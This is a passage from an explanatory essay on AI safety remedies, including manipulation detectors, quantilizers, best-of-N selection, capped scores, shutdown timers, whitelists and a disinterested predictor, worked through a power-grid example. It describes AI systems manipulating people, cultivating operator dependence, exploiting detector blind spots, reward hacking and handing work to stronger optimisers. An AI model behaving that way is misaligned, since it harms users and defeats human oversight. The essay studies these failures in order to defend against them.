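Dependence has no natural threshold, but engineers can create one by measuring something that changes early. At the utility with 100 skilled operators, engineers could switch the system off in a simulator twice a year and count the operators who can still balance the network by hand. In the earlier example, the utility loses 15% of these operators each year and has to start training replacements within about two and a half years. If the limit is set at 75, the two-year test triggers the alarm, with 72 operators left and about half a year to act.

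This test doesn't block anything, so it affects *r* but not *s*. If it raised the chance that people correct the problem from 50% to 90%, *r* would fall from about 0.5 to 0.15. The test takes some training time and would cause some false alarms. A limit of 95 would trigger an alarm after six months, when little was wrong, and managers might learn to ignore it. The test could also fail if operators practise only the simulated emergency. An unannounced drill with a different emergency would reveal that.

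Manipulation is harder to detect, because a detector has to judge individual conversations and few of them are harmful. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of conversations with Claude. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it catches 68 of the 76 severe cases and flags about 1,000 harmless ones, so 94% of its alarms are false. For half of its alarms to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one in 1,500 harmless conversations.

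Companies and regulators have mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, which avoids judging every conversation. They have disagreed about whether to include manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the tracked categories of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework that September, covering models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to assess four systemic risks, including harmful manipulation. Companies revise their frameworks often, so later versions may differ.

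Any such rule still needs a measurement, and the choice of measurement can decide whether a system crosses the threshold. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI systems shifted opinions by about 14 points, while coached debaters shifted them by 9.7. Those systems would cross a threshold of "more persuasive than the best people tested" but not one of ten points that last for half a year, because most of the effect had faded by then. A capability threshold also helps only if crossing it leads the company to add safeguards that stop manipulative acts.

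#### A general rule with a court behind it

Another option is to replace the list of harms with one broad category. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) proposes that AI systems should respect negative rights, such as the rights to life and property, which protect people from interference. A court-like system would decide what counts as a violation. AI systems would learn to predict its decisions and discard any plan it would probably rule against.

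This could lower *s* more than another narrow detector would, because the category may cover routes that nobody foresaw. Bajgar and Horenovsky expect narrow rules to work better in their own domains for a long time, but they worry that no rule will cover some new problems. But their proposal would start with rights that already have wide support, and it isn't obvious that a court would find a violation when operators gladly accept good advice until they can't work without it. A strong search could also find plans that the predictor approves but the court would reject. Sending a random sample of approved plans to the court would show how often this happens.

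#### How much does a leaky detector help?

In the earlier three-option example, blocking force led a strong optimiser (*k* = 3) to manipulate people instead, because manipulation gains it 9 and honest work gains it 6. This raised expected harm from 101 to 120.

Suppose engineers add a manipulation detector that stops 40% of attempts, and a failed attempt gains nothing and does no harm. If the system doesn't anticipate the detector, expected harm falls to 72. If it does anticipate the detector, the expected gain from manipulation is 5.4, less than the gain from honest work. The system then attempts manipulation 14% of the time, and expected harm falls to about 10. So a detector that misses most manipulation can still be very useful, provided its misses are random.

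They may not be. If the detector never recognises one subtle kind of manipulation, with a gain of 8.5 and the same harm, the system uses it almost every time and expected harm returns to 120. Tests on weak models may not reveal this. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, points out that adversarial failures like this don't appear until the optimisation is powerful enough. The best warning would probably be a gap between the detector's counts and an independent measure, such as interviews with users several months later.

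### Sample from ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a weaker search called a *quantilizer*. It starts from a *trusted distribution*, which gives each action a probability, for example based on how often skilled operators would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction *q* of the probability, and picks among them at random according to their probabilities. A 0.01-quantilizer picks from the top 1%. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer based on human actions as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

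Let *γ*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the trusted distribution and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding everything outside the top fraction *q* means that the remaining probabilities must grow by a factor of 1/*q* to add up to one again. No action can gain more than that, so

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *γ*(*a*)/*q*

Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm that each action does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

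Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *γ*(*a*)*c*(*a*)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of the trusted distribution. The derivation uses no facts about *c*, so the bound holds for every kind of harm, including those that no detector covers. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, which is probably safe even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten.

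The table shows the highest probability of a harm that the bound allows.

| Harm in the trusted distribution | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.01 | *q* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | No limit | No limit |

This protects well against clear-cut catastrophes, since skilled operators almost never blow up electrical transformers. It protects much less well against diffuse harms, because ordinary people fairly often flatter, mislead and make themselves indispensable.

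The three options show how *q* affects displacement. Suppose trusted people use force once in a million actions, manipulation once in 1,000, and otherwise work honestly. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer uses force once in 10,000 actions and manipulation 10% of the time. Expected harm is 12, compared with 101 for the strong optimiser. If a detector then blocks force, honest work replaces nearly all of it, and *s* is about 0.001. But with *q* = 0.001, manipulation and force make up the whole top slice. The quantilizer manipulates 99.9% of the time, and if a detector blocks force, *s* is one. Engineers therefore need to set *q* well above the share of trusted actions that do diffuse harm, but they may not know that share.

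#### Where the bound fails

The bound applies to a single choice, but making people dependent takes many. Suppose a campaign has six steps, and a trusted person would take each one independently with a probability of one in ten. The whole campaign then has a one in a million chance under the trusted distribution. But a 0.1-quantilizer that chooses each step separately can take every step with certainty, and so complete the campaign every time. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

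One solution is to sample an entire plan at once, so that the factor of 1/*q* applies only once. But then someone has to supply a trusted distribution over plans that last for years. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that harms are independent. Operators' dependence on the AI seems to break this assumption, since each piece of advice does more harm if earlier advice has weakened their skills.

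A quantilizer could also hand its task to a stronger optimiser. MIRI argues that it would avoid this if delegation were very unusual in the trusted distribution. That argument was more reassuring in 2015, when delegating to AI was less common. If the trusted distribution is based on today's engineers, and one in 100 of their actions is to give the problem to a capable AI agent, a 0.01-quantilizer might delegate every time.

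There is a less obvious condition on what the score leaves out. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits what people want into a score *U* that they write down and a hidden part that they don't. If the hidden part is never positive and costs the trusted people *k* on average, the quantilizer is guaranteed an expected value of at least

(average *U* over the top fraction *q*) − *k*/*q*

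Suppose trusted actions have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and *k* is 0.02. Copying the trusted people guarantees 0.48. A 0.2-quantilizer guarantees 0.8, which is the best possible here, and a 0.01-quantilizer guarantees only about −1. The best *q* depends on *k*, which is hard to measure because it concerns things people forgot to write down. Marklund and colleagues likewise show that a useful amount of limited optimisation exists, but not what that amount is.

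Carey proves that only plain imitation has a guarantee if the hidden part can be hugely positive as well as hugely negative. Trusted operators might do hidden damage with their highest-scoring actions and hidden good with the others, so that their average looks fine. The quantilizer would keep the damaging actions and discard the good ones. *When to use quantilization* considers this the right model for a fully general, autonomous system, whose actions could have complicated effects far into the future. It leaves open whether any important task meets the easier condition.

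#### What experiments and current systems suggest

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games, each with a flawed score. In a pinball game, a player could trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. Reinforcement learning exploited the flaw in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than it by the designer's real standard. A 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat imitation at making a simulated robot hop, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, even though one of them, pinball, was the only task that met the condition for the guarantee. A lack of examples may have been one difficulty, since the top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four games.

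Developers already use a similar method called *best-of-N*, in which a language model writes *N* responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. A response can be picked only if it is among the *N* samples, so its probability rises by a factor of at most *N*. The quantilizer bound therefore applies with *N* in place of 1/*q*. But here the starting distribution is the model's own output, which may not be trustworthy. If one response in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, choosing the best of 100 could raise that to one in 13. This is a concern if the reward model learned from user ratings, because users rated such conversations above average.

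*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) refines best-of-N with best-of-Poisson, which has a single setting that controls the expected number of samples. It comes very close to the ideal trade-off between a high score and staying near the original distribution. The distribution that achieves this ideal has the same form as the Boltzmann optimiser. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) refines best-of-N by lowering the scores of responses for which the reward model's estimates are uncertain. This should help with strange responses but may do little about flattery, which is common enough that a reward model could score it wrongly with low uncertainty.

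The main drawback of weakening the search is lost performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, expects the loss to be significant, because the limit restricts good plans as much as bad ones, and doesn't expect the benefit to justify it. The paper is more positive about rewarding only short-term outcomes in training, which gives a model no incentive to begin elaborate plans whose benefits come later. In experiments it cites, this method combined with approval of each step prevented language models from exploiting their reward over several steps. For the power grid, the method would remove the reward for cultivating dependence over years, but it wouldn't stop a system from misleading whoever approves the next step.

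Engineers could notice some failures of a quantilizer by comparing its record with that of the trusted people. If a 0.01-quantilizer consistently does something more than 100 times as often as they do, it isn't sampling as intended. But this check works only for harms that someone is counting, and the method was appealing because it also limits harms that no one is counting.

### Cap the score and set a shutdown date

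Davidad suggested two milder limits in *A list of core AI safety problems*. The first is to give a system no extra credit for raising its probability of success above a reasonable level, such as 98%, because in an uncertain world a system can almost always become slightly more certain of success by gaining more power.

Suppose honest forecasting keeps the power on with probability 98.5%, while control of the grid would raise that to 99.9%. With the score capped at 0.98, both plans score the same, so something else has to break the tie, such as a penalty for leaving the status quo. The cap lowers *s* only if some acceptable plan reaches it. If honest forecasting succeeds only 95% of the time, taking control still raises the score from 0.95 to 0.98.

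A commenter on *When to use quantilization* describes the same effect in schools that pay teachers for their students' test scores. If the bonus depends only on reaching a threshold, good teachers who care about real learning can reach it without teaching to the test, but bad teachers still have an incentive to teach to it.

The cap on expected success slightly raises the failure rate. With a 98% cap, a system may fail up to 20 tasks in 1,000 that a less limited system could have completed. If the system keeps acquiring data, permissions or computing power after its expected success has passed the cap, the cap probably isn't working.

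The second limit is a *shutdown timer*, which turns the system off on a fixed date. Gaining power then helps the system only if the benefits come before that date. Davidad prefers a timer to a shutdown button because it lets people change course regularly, as long as they are still physically and mentally intact. A one-year timer would remove most of the system's reason to make grid operators dependent, because that takes about six years. It could also lower *r*, since each shutdown gives people a chance to notice and correct the harm.

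But the utility will probably want to start the system again the next day. If it runs six one-year systems in a row, none of them has an incentive to weaken the operators' skills, but the skills fade anyway. After the sixth year only 38 of the 100 operators are left, two fewer than an emergency requires. So a timer can prevent a system from creating dependence deliberately, but dependence can still develop as a side effect. The clearest sign of failure would be managers repeatedly postponing the shutdown. A real shutdown of about a week each year would test this, though the utility would lose the system's help for that week. The timer also rules out projects that need one system to plan over a longer period.

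### Permit only listed actions

A *whitelist* permits only what someone has listed, whereas a detector permits everything except what someone has listed. Yudkowsky argues in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* that AI systems should work within approved kinds of strategy, instead of within all conceivable strategies minus the banned ones. The scripted speech that davidad proposed for solar-panel robots is a whitelist of sentences.

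A whitelist blocks unlisted actions by default, including ones nobody foresaw, so *s* is low for any harm that requires one. But most good ideas are unforeseen too, and the system can't use a better method it discovers until someone approves it.

A whitelist also checks actions one at a time. In the power grid story, the system offered forecasts, then advice, then a tool that carried out the advice, and a sensible utility would have approved each step. With 100 permitted actions, there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible sequences of ten, so nobody can review them all. A shorter list helps against manipulation, because a system that can only output a number for tomorrow's demand has little room to persuade anyone. It helps less against dependence, because a reliable number may be enough to make the utility depend on the system.

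Whitelists probably fail because people keep adding to them. Each request for an exception is reasonable, but after a few years the list permits most of what a general-purpose system would do. Engineers could watch for this by recording how many actions they add and remove each year.

### Train a predictor with no stake in the outcome

The remedies so far restrain a system that searches for good outcomes. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to build one that doesn't search for outcomes. Their predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed dataset. Most text in the dataset is recorded as a claim someone made, so the predictor learns to explain why people say things instead of imitating them.

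The central requirement is that the predictor be "disinterested", meaning that training never rewards it for what happens after people use its answers. It may forecast the effects of its own answers, but it gets no reward for making one effect more likely than another.

A *guardrail* then filters the predictor's answers. Designers specify a harmful event *H*, and the predictor estimates how much giving each answer would raise the log-odds of *H* compared with giving no answer. The system withholds an answer if the estimated increase reaches a limit *α*. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even with this guardrail, would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than a second limit, *A*<sub>safe</sub>, over the whole period of use.

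The theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>

To prove it, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and *C*<sub>bad</sub> is the most that training can multiply the share within a band. Multiplying the two gives an upper limit on the share in every band after training, and so on the overall chance of a dangerous predictor. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous in each band before training, and training could multiply that share by up to 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

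The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R*<sub>shell</sub> is tiny because serious harm needs many coordinated errors, and that *C*<sub>bad</sub> is small because nothing in training encourages those errors. They admit that neither number can be computed directly in practice.

#### Gradual influence over many users

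Their main example of a diffuse harm is a mental-health chatbot whose replies must pass the guardrail. *H* is severe harm to many users who were healthy at the start. The chatbot could cause *H* only if the predictor approved a long series of harmful replies to each user. Suppose there are 100 users with 100 critical replies each, and one predictor in 100 makes any given error. If the errors were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 errors would be 0.01<sup>10,000</sup>, or 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

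Bengio and colleagues offer this number only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. But the number depends heavily on independence. If the 10,000 errors had five independent causes, the share would be 10<sup>−10</sup>, and if they all had one cause, it would be one in 100. A predictor that slightly underrates the danger of flattery, for example, would make the same error with every user. Manipulation and dependence seem especially likely to have common causes, because one persuasive style or one convenient product can affect everybody.

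A shared error could also arise without deception. If the data contain little evidence that a certain kind of advice makes people dependent, even the ideal predictor would rate that advice as safe. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it measures danger by the ideal predictor's estimates.

Small effects can also add up. Suppose *H* starts with a probability of one in 10,000 and each released answer adds 0.01 to its log-odds, just under the per-answer limit. If the increases add, *H* has a probability of about 69% after 1,000 answers. Designers could instead limit the total increase. To keep the odds of *H* from more than doubling over 1,000 answers, they would have to limit the total to 0.69, or about 0.0007 per answer. Probably no one could estimate the effect of one chatbot reply that precisely. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that acceptable answers could combine into a larger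 effect, and treat the limit on the total as something designers must check or assume.

Lock-in can fit the scheme if designers define *H* as one actor holding more than a stated share of economic or political resources, though this definition too must be chosen carefully. Even then, the formal disinterest requirement could allow a tendency to hold things in place. In a simplified example, forecasts influence whether a number moves up or down. The requirement rules out steering the number to a target on one side of zero, but it permits pulling the number back to zero from both sides.

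#### What the predictor would do to *s* and *r*

Training a predictor this way gives it no incentive to look for another route when the guardrail withholds an answer, so *s* should be close to zero. That changes if someone uses the predictor as a guardrail for an ordinary AI agent. The predictor then becomes one more detector, because the agent may search for harmful actions whose risk it underestimates. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of such agents to future work.

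The guardrail also rests on the assumption that giving no answer is safe. If grid operators can no longer manage without the AI, withholding an answer could cause a blackout. The method is therefore safest if a utility adopts it before its operators become dependent on the AI.

The training rule excludes reinforcement learning on real-world results, which developers rely on to make capable agents, and it's uncertain how much less useful this would make the predictor. Bengio and colleagues argue that it could keep the predictive abilities of a language model, but they haven't built one to confirm this. They propose testing the safety argument by searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar accuracy. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

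### Match the remedy to the optimiser

If *r* is below one, a detector for a crisp catastrophe helps however strong the optimiser is, and weakening the search is an extra precaution. If *r* is above one, a strong optimiser's *s* may well exceed the break-even value of 1/*r*, so engineers should weaken the search or guard the second route before they rely on the detector. They should treat a system of unknown strength as strong until a displacement test shows otherwise.

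People can come to depend on a system because it is useful, and none of these limits on the search prevents that. The skills test for operators is therefore worth running in every case below.

| Optimiser | *r* | Remedy | Reason to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (*s* below 0.5) | Below 1 | Add detectors for crisp catastrophes | The next model has a higher *s* |
| Weak (*s* below 0.5) | 1 to 5 | Add a detector only if the measured *s* is below 1/*r*, and watch the second route | Independent measures show more harm than the detectors do |
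| Strong (*s* of 0.5 to 1) | Below 1 | Add detectors, then a capped score and a shutdown timer | Managers postpone shutdowns, or the people who could correct the harm are leaving |
| Strong (*s* of 0.5 to 1) | 1 to 5 | First use a whitelist, a quantilizer with a fairly large *q* or a disinterested predictor, then add detectors | The whitelist keeps growing, or the system hands work to a stronger optimiser |
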